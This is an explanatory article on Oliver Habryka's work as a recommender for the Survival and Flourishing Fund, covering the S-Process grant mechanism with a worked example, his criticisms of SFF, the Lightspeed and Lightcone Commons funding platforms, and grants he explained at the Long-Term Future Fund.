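# Oliver Habryka as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund

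## How the S-Process works and when Habryka took part

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for groups that work on the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. It recommends grants to a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of Tallinn's giving goes to work on the dangers of advanced AI. For each round, SFF brings in a changing group of outside evaluators, called recommenders. Oliver Habryka was a recommender in at least four rounds between 2019 and 2021. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. He also helped build the method SFF uses to turn recommenders' opinions into grant amounts, and Lightcone has received money through it.

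SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for Simulation Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) explained that the name comes from the many "what if" cases participants can run, such as what would happen if a certain amount of money were allocated according to one person's judgment. Each recommender keeps a separate set of valuations to the end, rather than agreeing on one list as an ordinary grant committee would, and the funders choose how much money to allocate according to each set.

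### A round from start to finish

The latest round for which SFF named Habryka as a recommender was in the second half of 2021. Applications closed on 23 August, and an estimated $8 million to $12 million was due to be paid out at the end of November, according to the forum notice *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021). The grants later listed in SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) total $9.6 million.

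Tallinn chose the recommenders. He took some input from the other funders, asked a pool of candidates whether they wanted to take part, and narrowed the pool using a few rules of thumb and some chance. He wanted a variety of outlooks and a mix of new and returning people. The candidates then read the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on these at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it or join the debate.

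At the same meeting, the recommenders divided up the applicants to investigate and discussed the goal of survival and flourishing as the funders would understand it. Everyone then went through the whole list and entered initial numbers. After that they read, did research and held calls with applicants. They also had two more full meetings, with an optional one in between, each lasting hours. The software identified the applicants on whom the recommenders disagreed most, and the group voted on which of those disagreements were worth its time. Recommenders could change their numbers until late in the last meeting, when the inputs locked. By then they were focusing mostly on the few decisions that could still change where money went.

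### What a recommender enters

A recommender does not enter a sum to grant. The input is a marginal value function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at an organisation, given what it has already received. In late 2021 Habryka, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and their fellow recommenders drew each of these curves with three settings:

- the value of the first dollar;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the amount beyond which more money would do no good;
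- the curvature of the line between those two points.

With no curvature, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *v* and additional dollars stop being useful at *L*, the next dollar after *x* dollars is worth *v* × (1 − *x*/*L*). Halfway to *L*, a dollar does half as much good as the first. With curvature, the value can stay high for longer and then drop, or it can drop early.

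This had the odd side effect of rewarding applicants who asked for a lot of money and had a credible use for it. If a recommender thinks a charity can use only $200,000 and sets that as the last useful dollar, the curve falls so fast that the charity will probably get less. If the recommender instead sets it at $400,000, based on some story about what the extra would pay for, the charity has a good chance of getting $200,000 or more.

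The list also contained an invented applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round. Recommenders rated it like any other applicant.

### Taking turns

Once the recommenders have submitted their curves, the software allocates the money by having simulated copies of them take turns, a rule SFF later described in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). On each turn, one simulated recommender gives a fixed amount, $1,000 in 2021, to the applicant where the next dollar would do the most good according to that recommender's curves. The curves are based on total funding, so money from one recommender makes that applicant less appealing to all the others. This continues until the budgets are spent.

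In an invented example, recommenders A and B each have $50,000 to allocate among applicants P, Q and R, and A goes first. For every applicant, the value of each additional dollar falls linearly, reaching zero at $100,000 of total funding. A values the first dollar to P at 10, to Q at 5 and to R at 0. B values the first dollar to P at 8, to Q at 0 and to R at 6.

| Turns | A gives | B gives | P has | Q has | R has |
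|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | $12,000 to P | $12,000 to P | $24,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 13–38 | $26,000 to P | $26,000 to R | $50,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| 39–50 | $4,000 to P, $8,000 to Q | $12,000 to R | $54,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 |

At first, A and B both prefer P. Each $1,000 that P receives from either of them lowers A's rating of the next dollar to P by 0.1 and B's by 0.08. A's thirteenth turn brings P's total to $25,000. By then B's rating of P has fallen from 8 to 6, the same as B's rating of R, which has received nothing. B switches to R and never returns to P, because A keeps giving to P and so keeps lowering B's rating of it.

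A carries on alone until P has $50,000. There A's rating of P has halved to 5 and Q has caught up. A has $12,000 left and spends it so as to keep the two level. P's curve is twice as steep as Q's, so two turns go to Q for every one that goes to P. (At two points in the run there is a tie; breaking it the other way moves the totals by about $1,000.)

One enthusiast is enough in the sense that R gets 38% of the money even though A thinks it is worthless. A's low rating takes nothing away from R, because A and B draw on separate budgets and B needs nobody's agreement. If a committee averaged the two sets of ratings and spent the same $100,000, P would start at 9, R at 3 and Q at 2.5, and the committee would give about $74,000 to P, $21,000 to R and $5,000 to Q. SFF has since added such an average as another participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which accounted for $1.69 million of the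 $19.01 million in SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

In late 2021, the recommenders had plenty of money compared with the number of good places they knew of to give it. Any one of them, given the whole pot, would have returned a substantial part of it, and the group came close to spending it all only by combining the places each person liked. An applicant mostly had to look better than "hold" to one recommender, even if that person wasn't enthusiastic. After that, the size of the grant depended heavily on how much the applicant could plausibly use.

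Through the first half of 2021, any recommender could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant. A veto kept the grant off SFF's published list, but the funder could still pay it. SFF dropped the veto wording in the second half of that year, and by 2022 it was using asterisks to mark grants that a recommender wanted to publicly disown.

### The funders' weights

So far A and B have had equal budgets. In practice the funders set the budgets, using the same kind of curve for recommenders. A funder states how valuable it is to defer to A, and how fast that value falls as more money goes through A. If a funder in the example trusted A alone with the whole $100,000, P would get about $67,000, Q about $33,000 and R nothing. In the second half of 2021, the recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least, or three times as much counting what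 went to "hold". Recommenders did not know their budgets when they began, so their curves had to make sense over a wide range of amounts.

Several funders can use the same valuations and end up with different lists of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and SFF itself as funders. Tallinn's list had sixteen grants and McCaleb's had five. They gave nearly the same amount to the Topos Institute, $151,000 and $144,000 respectively, but the $543,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came from Tallinn alone.

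In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, Habryka said that the funder picks which recommenders to back, sees which grants another million dollars would produce, and only then settles on a total, which may be zero. The funder decides last, he said, because somebody has to watch for gaming. In the example, suppose B pretends to see no value in P. A then spends all $50,000 on P, and B spends all $50,000 on R. Compared with the honest outcome, P gets only $4,000 less, R gets $12,000 more, and Q gets nothing. By B's true ratings, this result is about 5% better. No rule in the algorithm prevents this, but a funder who reads B's reasoning can notice it and send less money through B. Funders could also adjust the final amounts by hand and make grants that the round had not endorsed.

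Later rounds also include speculation grants, a faster form of funding awarded before the round ends. SFF then deducts each grant from the round's recommendation. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) reported that in the first half of 2022, the Topos Institute had already been awarded $50,000 when the round recommended $397,000, so $347,000 remained to be paid. The Foresight Institute had a speculation grant of $80,000 and a recommendation of only $15,000, but its grant was not reduced.

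### The rounds in which Habryka served

After each round SFF publishes the names of those recommenders who agree to it. Habryka's name is on four of these lists.

| Round | Named alongside Habryka | Named, out of all | Funders | Listed grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad | 5 of 6 | Tallinn, SFF | $2.0 million |
| 2020-H2 | Eric Rogstad | 2 of 6 | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | $3.6 million |
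| 2021-H1 | Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Adam Marblestone | 4 of 6 | Tallinn, McCaleb | $9.8 million |
| 2021-H2 | Beth Barnes, Zvi Mowshowitz | 3 of 6 | Tallinn, McCaleb, The Casey and Family Foundation | $9.6 million |

The listed grants total about $25 million. SFF's announcements for these rounds have no breakdown by recommender, so Habryka's share is unknown. An equal split would make his share a little over $4 million, but the weights were not equal, so that figure is a rough estimate at best.

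Habryka's name is missing from four later lists of recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) names Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant, and SFF named Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo for the first half of 2023. It named six of twelve recommenders in 2024 and nine of twelve in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Fifteen seats in those four rounds were anonymous, and Habryka could have held one of them. That seems unlikely to me, because he had let SFF print his name four times before, but nothing rules it out.

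It is unclear whether Habryka served in 2020-H1, 2022-H1 or 2023-H2. A catalogue abstract of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* (2019) lists the funders and some of the grantees, including LessWrong, but no recommenders. Five people served in 2022-H1 and six in 2023-H2. During 2023-H2, Lightcone was running its own round, Lightspeed Grants, which used the S-Process and had Tallinn as its largest funder. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) noted that the two rounds ran at the same time with different groups of recommenders, which makes it somewhat less likely that Habryka was a recommender for SFF in that round.

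### Who built the process

"I historically built the S-Process," Habryka told Chen, adding that he had collaborated a lot with SFF on it. Chen warns that the transcript, which an AI edited for readability, sometimes distorts what a speaker meant. Lightcone Infrastructure shares the credit more evenly on its fundraising page, where it says it built the S-Process "together with SFF". Habryka (2026) likewise writes in *Lightcone Commons* that he and his team developed the software with Andrew Critch, the company Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) and others, and that it has distributed more than $100 million through SFF and Lightspeed Grants. Critch is an AI safety researcher who sits on SFF's small board, and he and Habryka were both recommenders in the 2019 round.

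Habryka or his organisation made all of these statements, but they did not claim sole authorship, and the statements fit what SFF published at the time. The S-Process was a spreadsheet in 2019 and 2020 and had become an app by the time of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). It is safe to call Habryka a principal developer of the software. It is much less clear who thought of the value curves and the turn-taking, because none of these accounts separates coming up with the ideas from writing the code. Critch may well have as good a claim to the ideas as Habryka.

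Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported after a fourth round as a recommender that the core of the design was the same as in 2021, apart from a preliminary round of evaluation. Habryka changed the arithmetic for Lightcone Commons, the funding platform he launched in July 2026. Participants who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the funding level they all want, and anyone who wants a higher level pays the rest. Under this rule, B in the invented example would put about $23,000 into P, instead of $12,000 under turn-taking, and R would end up with $27,000.

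## Habryka's case for the S-Process and against the way SFF runs it

Habryka's argument for the S-Process starts with why rich people find it hard to give their money away. He told Chen in 2026 that people pay close attention to their fortune while making it, but are usually busy with something else by the time they turn to charity. They have to hand the job to somebody, and they have few ways to check that person's work. A company can be judged by its sales, but a group trying to prevent a disaster has no measure that clear, so a donor can't easily tell a good grantmaker from a persuasive one. An adviser who diverts even 5% of a large fortune costs the donor many millions of dollars. Habryka thinks donors therefore tend to pick a relative or an old friend, who may not be good at choosing grants.

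He thinks GiveWell, a charity evaluator, once had a good answer, which was to publish reasoning that anyone could check. That record helped persuade Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to give much larger sums through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Habryka believes Coefficient Giving has largely stopped doing this. Longview, which advises large donors, relies on close relationships with them instead, and he says this limits it to grants that look respectable. He expects many employees of the AI company Anthropic to feel burned within a year or two, once they learn how many grants their advisers never showed them. Habryka was about to launch a rival to these organisations when he said this.

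### Why the funder goes last

The funder decides the total last, so someone who planned to give $2 million can read the recommenders' reasoning, find it poor, and give $200,000 or nothing. Funders also don't need to set up an endowment or hire permanent staff. Habryka considers this the main attraction for donors and thinks SFF has explained it badly. Chen, who follows funding processes unusually closely, had assumed that funders gave their money to the recommenders at the start.

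Habryka also likes the process because its recommenders have other jobs. He distrusts full-time grantmaking because he thinks professional grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge, and he would rather have researchers and founders do it on the side.

Letting the donor decide last solves only part of the trust problem. The donor can see where the money would go but still has to trust the recommenders about whether it will do any good. Someone else also limits the donor's options by deciding who may apply and who may recommend. Most of Habryka's disagreement with SFF is about those limits.

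SFF's history is mixed evidence for his argument. If going last reassured wary donors, more of them should have joined over time. Tallinn had two co-funders in the second half of 2021 and one, the Future of Life Institute, in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). By 2025, SFF listed only Tallinn. Habryka can attribute this to poor marketing and too many restrictions, but distrust may never have been the main thing keeping donors away.

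### Gaming

Going last also lets the funder catch gaming, where a recommender ranks a good organisation low and leaves others to pay for it, as B did with P in the invented example. B's trick works only if A stays honest. If A also pretended that P was worthless, A would spend everything on Q, B would spend everything on R, and P would get nothing. By their own true ratings, A and B would each get less than half the value they would have got if both had been honest.

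The funder's penalty for gaming doesn't have to be large. If the funder moves $12,000 of B's $50,000 to A, that exactly restores the honest result, because an honest B would have given P $12,000. If the funder moves more, B ends up worse off than if B had told the truth.

The harder part is telling whether B's low rating of P is sincere, since the funder can only judge that from B's notes and arguments. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the recommenders should spend about ten hours reading and watching their debates. That is probably enough time to catch someone who dismisses an obviously strong organisation for no reason, but I doubt the funder would catch a recommender who slightly understates twenty ratings.

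### What Habryka says is wrong with SFF

Habryka says he is very proud of what he built with SFF, but he criticizes the small board that runs it, which includes Critch and Eric Rogstad. His best guess is that the board has been too risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants to allow. Chen's AI-edited transcript misspells Rogstad as "Rockstead" and merges some questions with the answers, so claims that depend on exact wording need checking against the audio.

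An SFF decision about speculation grants, which organisations can get without waiting for the main round, pushed Habryka into building an alternative. According to him, SFF blocked all speculation grants to advocacy groups in 2026, when about 25 organisations had effectively heard that money was on its way. He first guessed that $5 million to $6 million was at stake, then widened the range to between $3 million and $10 million. He knew of one grant of $500,000. Chen puts the usual size of a round at $20 million, so even the low end would be 15% of a year's money. But these are guesses by someone outside SFF's management, and Habryka also called the grants "delayed", so the main round may still have funded some of the same groups.

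The only reason he relayed was that SFF did not want advocacy in the speculation process. SFF had no general objection to advocacy that spring, since its call for applications invited policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy for animals. But it had never promised speculation grantors full discretion, and it expects them to weigh SFF's mission and Tallinn's priorities alongside their own judgement. The motive may have been legal, since US charities face limits on lobbying and a fast grant leaves little time to check for it, but that is conjecture. Whatever the motive, Habryka has a point about the timing, because organisations make plans around money they expect within weeks.

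He also objects to a recent rule on violence. As he describes it, SFF permanently bars anyone who does anything that remotely looks like advocating violence, including making jokes in which a fictional character does so. A funder of work on AI risk has good reason to avoid any association with violence, because one incident could discredit every group it supports. Habryka worries about combining a vague rule with a lifetime penalty. If people can't tell what the rule prohibits and can never recover from breaking it, they will also avoid a lot of harmless speech, and anyone with a grudge can search for an old joke to use against them. The argument is sound if the rule is as broad as he says. A rule that covered only sincere calls for violence would do much less damage, and his summary is too vague to show which kind SFF adopted.

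His other complaints are about procedure, and SFF has at least a partial answer to most of them.

Habryka says SFF applicants have to fill in several forms and a Google Doc, can lose a grant by forgetting one piece, and must explain why they need money quickly even if they don't. He says he has tried to fix this for years. Chen, who applied in 2026 and helped others apply, called it the most complicated application he had seen, though he praised SFF for making unrestricted grants. SFF says its main form submits the speculation request automatically and that applicants can edit their answers afterwards. Applicants to a theme round, such as the one on climate change, must also fill in a supplementary form.

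Habryka originally wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that an application needed a speculation grant before a round would consider it. A commenter writing on SFF's behalf replied that any recommender can add an application without one. Habryka softened his wording but said he still wouldn't tell anyone that the grant was optional in practice. SFF's own account supports him, since it says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant and that recommenders rarely add applications.

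Habryka told Chen it was "insane" that SFF wants every recommender to read every application. SFF says recommenders' time is limited, so it asks them only to skim the applications that have speculation grants. When the same commenter made this point, Habryka said he had meant skimming, and rewrote the sentence.

Even skimming every application takes a lot of time. Mowshowitz counted more than 200 applications in the 2026 round after the filter, and SFF expected each recommender to work about 30 hours. At five minutes per application, the skim alone would take nearly 17 hours. Still, one enthusiast can be enough to get an organisation funded, so an unusual project has a better chance if every recommender at least glances at it. If they all keep to their own fields, a recommender who would have backed a project that falls between those fields may never see it.

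The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs one main round a year, which Habryka finds slow for applicants and unpleasant for funders, who get only one chance to decide. SFF says a round takes six to eight months. In 2026, applications for the main round closed on 22 April, with recommendations expected in September and payment by the end of the year. SFF's remedy is speculation grants, most of which reach the organisation within a month of approval. Habryka accepts that these make the yearly schedule less bad than it sounds, which is partly why the block on advocacy groups angered him so much.

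### Objections to the mechanism itself

Habryka wants to keep the mechanism and change the way SFF manages it. Mowshowitz had doubts about the mechanism after his first round as a recommender in 2021, partly because a single recommender can fund something the others think is harmful. In the invented example, R would receive the same $38,000 even if A thought it dangerous and rated it far below zero. A can argue against R at a meeting, and the funder can give B less money, but the algorithm cannot count the harm.

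Another of his objections was the reward for large requests. The formula for a straight curve shows how strong the effect is. If a recommender stops giving when the next dollar is worth only *m*, because other applicants are then just as good, an applicant whose first dollar is worth *v* and whose last useful dollar is *L* ends up with

*x* = *L* × (1 − *m*/*v*).

If *v* is 10 and *m* is 5, the applicant gets half of *L*. Doubling the amount an applicant can plausibly use therefore doubles the grant, even though the first dollar does no more good. A sceptical recommender can set *L* lower than the applicant would like, but has to find time to work out what the applicant really needs.

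Habryka's third objection was that recommenders have too little time, and this problem has become more serious. By 2026 he was spending well over the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time. He thought the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, although his overall view of it was still positive. His preference for part-time recommenders makes the problem harder to solve. People with demanding jobs in the field know things that a professional grantmaker doesn't, but they don't have time to investigate 200 organisations.

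### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka first tried to improve on SFF's process with Lightspeed Grants in 2023. It had a budget of $5 million and accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. The application was supposed to take an hour or two. Unlike SFF, it let individuals apply without a charity to sponsor them. Applicants who asked for a quick decision were due to hear within 14 days, and everyone else within 60. The quick grants came from the budgets of SFF's own speculation grantors.

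Habryka also wanted to end what he called donor-chicken, in which each donor waits for another to fund a project first. Lightspeed's algorithm first calculated what each recommender would fund alone. If four recommenders each gave the same organisation $1,000, the software left it with $1,000 in total and returned $750 to each of them to spend on their next choice. It repeated this until almost nothing was left to return.

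The round distributed about $10 million, twice the original budget. Habryka gave that figure in the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, where he also said that extra money had arrived late and led him to reverse some rejections. Another participant recalled that decisions took much longer than expected but that Lightspeed kept applicants well informed. Habryka disputed the delay, saying that everyone had an answer about fast funding within two weeks and that the main decisions came out at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

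Lightspeed showed that Habryka could run the S-Process with a much shorter application, but it never ran a second round. Habryka's main explanation was that nobody would pay for the work of running it. Lightcone had paid five recommenders $20,000 each and spent roughly eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He thought he would need about $500,000 a year to continue. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would pay only for work on LessWrong, and soon stopped paying for that too. Lightcone was also facing a lawsuit from FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange.

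### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons charges funders 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for the largest funders. The platform gets 3% and the recommenders whose advice the funders follow get 2%. On a $20 million round, the platform's share would be up to $600,000, more than Habryka had wanted for a year of Lightspeed. The table compares the new platform with SFF's arrangements for 2026.

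| | SFF in 2026 | Lightcone Commons at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One main round, three theme rounds | One every three months |
| Funders | Tallinn | Anyone giving away $100,000 or more a year |
| Way into a round | A speculation grant or, rarely, a recommender's choice | A four-part application, or a recommender's suggestion without one |
| Required reading | A skim of every application with a speculation grant | None |
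| Recommenders' meetings | Required | Optional |
| Special themes | Freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare, human enhancement | None run by the platform |
| Matching pledges | A separate programme | No special treatment |

SFF created the theme rounds for work that earlier rounds had tended to pass over. It uses matching pledges, which pay out as other donors give, to make its grantees less dependent on a single source of funding. Habryka thinks special themes are too opinionated for a platform that is supposed to be neutral. He also thinks recommenders can judge for themselves whether a matching pledge makes a grant more worthwhile.

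The Commons gives recommenders more time. Habryka asks them for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 in each round, and they can build on their earlier work instead of starting again. The Commons doesn't obviously solve the problem of large requests, because recommenders still fund each project until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

The new rule for splitting costs may make gaming more tempting. It makes an honest B pay more towards P, so B would gain about 12% by B's own ratings from pretending to see no value in P, compared with 5% under turn-taking. The Commons therefore relies even more on funders to notice gaming. It helps them by showing every recommender's funding order to all the funders and other recommenders by default.

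The 2% fee creates another problem, because a recommender on the Commons earns nothing for advising a funder to keep the money. Lightspeed paid its recommenders a flat amount, so they lost nothing by giving that advice.

Habryka departs furthest from SFF on the question of harm. The Commons doesn't limit what recommenders may suggest or let anyone block another funder's grant. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the organisation directly. Habryka would rather have people with strong disagreements criticise each other's plans openly and share the cost of what they agree on. This addresses his complaints about SFF's restrictions but not Mowshowitz's first objection. He has taken the danger seriously in other settings, telling Chen that anyone trying to influence the course of AI should think there is a substantial chance they are making things worse, and that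 an incubator could end up helping people who do. The same warning applies to the Commons, which moves $20 million every three months.

The organiser still has influence. Habryka personally selects the recommenders, apart from those whom funders bring with them, and Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars before the recommenders read it. One commenter on the launch post asked whether those ratings would affect where the money went. They very likely will, because there are thousands of applications and recommenders aren't required to read any of them. Funders and recommenders can get around this influence more easily than at SFF, because a recommender may propose any organisation in the world, but they have to know about the organisation first.

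Donors did show interest in the first round. Habryka's tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others also gave $10 million. It also included about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million in total from two anonymous donors, and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. With two smaller donors, the total excluding Tallinn was more than $14 million, enough to meet his condition if most of them stayed. This is better evidence for Habryka's argument than anything in SFF's recent history, since Moskovitz already had a large foundation to give through. Any of the donors could still withdraw, and Habryka forecast $15 million to $25 million for the round.

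By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were settled and published a report on what the round had funded. The platform had also begun taking applications through the Epistemics Fund, an outside programme sponsored by the research nonprofit Ought. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, anyone who applies that way also enters the ordinary round, so a sponsor can seek projects on its own theme while the other funders can still consider them.

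## What is known of the organisations he favoured

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't disclose whose valuations led to a grant, so a grant from one of Habryka's rounds doesn't prove that he backed the organisation. From the first round in which he served, SFF warned that its list of grants did not represent the group's average opinion. In the invented example, the list wouldn't show whether A or B had funded R.

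Grant sizes don't show which organisations Habryka favoured either. In the $9.6 million round of late 2021, the largest of the six recommenders' budgets was about twice the smallest. Habryka's share was therefore between about $0.9 million (one-eleventh of the total, if he had half as much as each of the other five) and about $2.7 million (two-sevenths, if he had twice as much as each of them). Even at the higher figure, the others directed almost $6.9 million, several times the largest grant on the list, so they could have paid for any one grant without him.

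Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of any colleagues who asked for it. Habryka does not appear to have published his.

### The field he chose from

The table lists the largest recipients in his four known rounds, with the funders' grants added together. It leaves out LessWrong, Lightcone, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a separate fund that Habryka helped manage.

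| Round | Largest other recipients |
|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | Longevity Research Institute, $300,000; Ought, $250,000; Median Group, $170,000 |
| 2020-H2 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $779,000; Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $543,000; Future of Life Institute, $370,000 |
| 2021-H1 | Alpenglow, $1,013,000; David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, $1,000,000; Andrew Critch's work at UC Berkeley, $898,000 |
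| 2021-H2 | Center on Long-Term Risk, $1,218,000; Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, $979,000; Alpenglow, $885,000 |

Much of this money went to research on AI safety and to policy groups such as Alpenglow, in Britain. The smaller grants ranged more widely, and in 2019 included $100,000 for a meditation project and $30,000 for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the legal rights of nature. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka mentioned advocacy for the rights of rivers as an example of how varied Tallinn's giving has been. The remark doesn't show whether Habryka would have funded such work himself.

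### The veto

Until mid-2021, any recommender could keep a grant off the published list, so Habryka chose not to veto any of the organisations on his first three lists. This is weak evidence that he approved of them, since he could have rated an organisation at zero and still seen no reason to stop his colleagues from endorsing it.

An organisation's absence is even harder to interpret. It may not have applied, or no recommender may have wanted to fund it. The paperwork may have been unfinished when SFF published the list, or any of the six recommenders may have used the veto. In 2020 SFF promised to show all grants from its own money on its homepage, endorsed or not, which allows a partial check. If a grant appears there but not on the round's list, somebody may have vetoed it, but the homepage wouldn't identify that person. The promise did not cover grants from Tallinn or McCaleb.

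Habryka's fourth round had no veto wording, so a place on that list doesn't even show that he let the endorsement stand.

### The grants he signed at another fund

The best evidence of Habryka's taste comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly pays individuals and small projects. Its managers discussed and voted on grants together, and then one of them signed an explanation of each. Habryka signed four explanations in the fund's *April 2020* (2020), four in its September 2020 report, and five in its *May 2021* (2021). These thirteen grants total $619,000.

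| Report | Grants that Habryka explained |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Metaculus, $65,000; Tushant Jha, $40,000; Will Bradshaw, $25,000; Sofia Jativa Vega, $7,700 |
| September 2020 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $75,000; Robert Miles, $60,000; Alex Turner, $30,000; a Cambridge summer programme, $26,300 |
| May 2021 | AI Safety Camp, $85,000; David Manheim, $80,000; Logan Strohl, $80,000; Alex Turner, $30,000; a summer programme for school students, $15,000 |

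Robert Miles explains AI safety on YouTube. Habryka liked that Miles treated alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a technical matter for computer scientists and kept it out of politics. He also thought Miles didn't sacrifice accuracy to win viewers. Average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to around 100,000 since an earlier grant. Habryka said it would not surprise him if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI safety in the past year had done so through the channel, but he offered no survey as evidence.

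Habryka's main doubt was whether more people should be discovering the field. He put at least a 5% chance on rapid growth being bad for it at that point, because newcomers might spread bad ideas or make it harder for researchers to coordinate. He supported the grant partly because he trusted Miles to change course if growth proved harmful.

A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund report raised the more practical objection that Miles had made only four videos in a year and somebody else could make many more for $60,000. Others replied that he had made three more for another channel and that a new presenter would need years to build such an audience. One of them put his output at about 500,000 views, or 12 cents of grant money per view. Miles had other income, so the full cost was higher, but the defenders still seem right that replacing him would have been poor value. Their argument doesn't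 answer Habryka's own doubt, because reaching an audience cheaply is no advantage if the field is better off growing slowly.

### Doubts about academic research

Habryka was less sure about the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley that wanted $75,000 to hire an engineer. He credited much of its value to Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research and was about to leave. He was also sceptical of safety research tailored too closely to mainstream machine learning. Several authors had told him that to get through peer review they had to cut their papers' most important contributions to alignment, and often had to add material likely to confuse readers, such as simulations with obvious results.

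He still supported the grant, because CHAI had helped Shah do good work and might do the same for others. He saw about a 20% chance that he would change his mind about how much good such grants would do in future.

CHAI then received the largest grant of SFF's round in the same half of the year, $779,000 from Tallinn, with Habryka as one of the six recommenders. His LTFF report is equally consistent with his having directed a good part of that money or none of it, but it suggests his curve for CHAI would have fallen fairly early. He thought more money was unlikely to increase the output of Stuart Russell, the centre's best-known researcher, and might reduce it by giving him more to manage.

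### Backing people whose projects he doubted

Alex Turner was a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are ways to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka first supported him in 2019, though he thought the approach very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without the support of researchers he trusted. But he admired how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics from textbooks, asked for criticism early and made an effort to explain his results. By September 2020, Habryka had become more open to the research itself, though he was still sceptical.

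He took a similar view of David Manheim, a policy researcher. In 2019 he was not excited about Manheim's project but trusted his judgement about what to work on. That trust depended heavily on Manheim's public writing, and Habryka said he would hesitate to fund him again if the writing stopped. The $80,000 in 2021 was for a group Manheim co-led that was mapping what experts disagree about when they estimate the risks from AI. Habryka found the plan rather vague and expected the money mainly to give promising people time to think.

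Logan Strohl, who received $80,000, was developing a method to help researchers make progress on questions too confusing to study in the usual ways. Habryka thought it quite likely that nothing much would come of this, but saw some chance that it would help many alignment researchers in a way that few other projects could.

In several of these cases Habryka relied on references. Tushant Jha had published little, and Habryka recommended $40,000 mostly because of strong references and a few good conversations. Relying on references is reasonable when a grant is small and there isn't much to read, but it favours applicants who already know the people a grantmaker trusts. Jha's case also shows that Habryka liked public work but did not strictly require it.

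He gathered his own evidence when a project applied repeatedly. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out alignment research, had received several LTFF grants, and he had once called it the recommendation he was least sure of in its round. Before recommending $85,000 in 2021, he surveyed some former participants and talked to others who had gone on to do promising work. Some described very large benefits and none reported serious harm. He still thought the camp had too little mentoring, but he had come to believe that newcomers needed more events like it. He had earlier declined to support the full $150,000 requested by Metaculus, a forecasting site, but became keener after it found a full-time leader and he had used it more himself.

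### What he has said since

Habryka seems to have held applicants to SFF and the LTFF to a similar standard. In 2023, after evaluating applications to Lightspeed Grants, he estimated that $15 million to $20 million of the roughly $150 million requested, or about 10% to 13%, met the bar he had used for those two funds. He thought he might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He also wrote that the round had received more than 600 applications, which somewhat overwhelmed it, and that many could not be evaluated as well as he wanted.

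Lightspeed's grants don't show which organisations Habryka favoured any better than SFF's do, because Lightspeed also had several recommenders. SFF's total for the second half of 2023 included $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed.

In 2026, Habryka told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he had loved Shah's newsletter, which he had also praised six years earlier. He called Manifund, a funding platform, and Manifold, a prediction market, great pieces of infrastructure. Both projects are partly Chen's work, and Chen had just asked what Habryka admired about him, so the compliment is somewhat weaker evidence of Habryka's views. But it fits his earlier support for Metaculus and his wish for a better AI safety journal that would pay people to review good work. He said starting such a journal would be at the top of his list if he had the time.

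He also remains sceptical of research aimed at the wrong target. He told Chen that a lot of alignment research consists of raising scores on benchmarks that don't track the real problem well enough. He named no organisation, so his remark doesn't show which applicants he would mark down for this.

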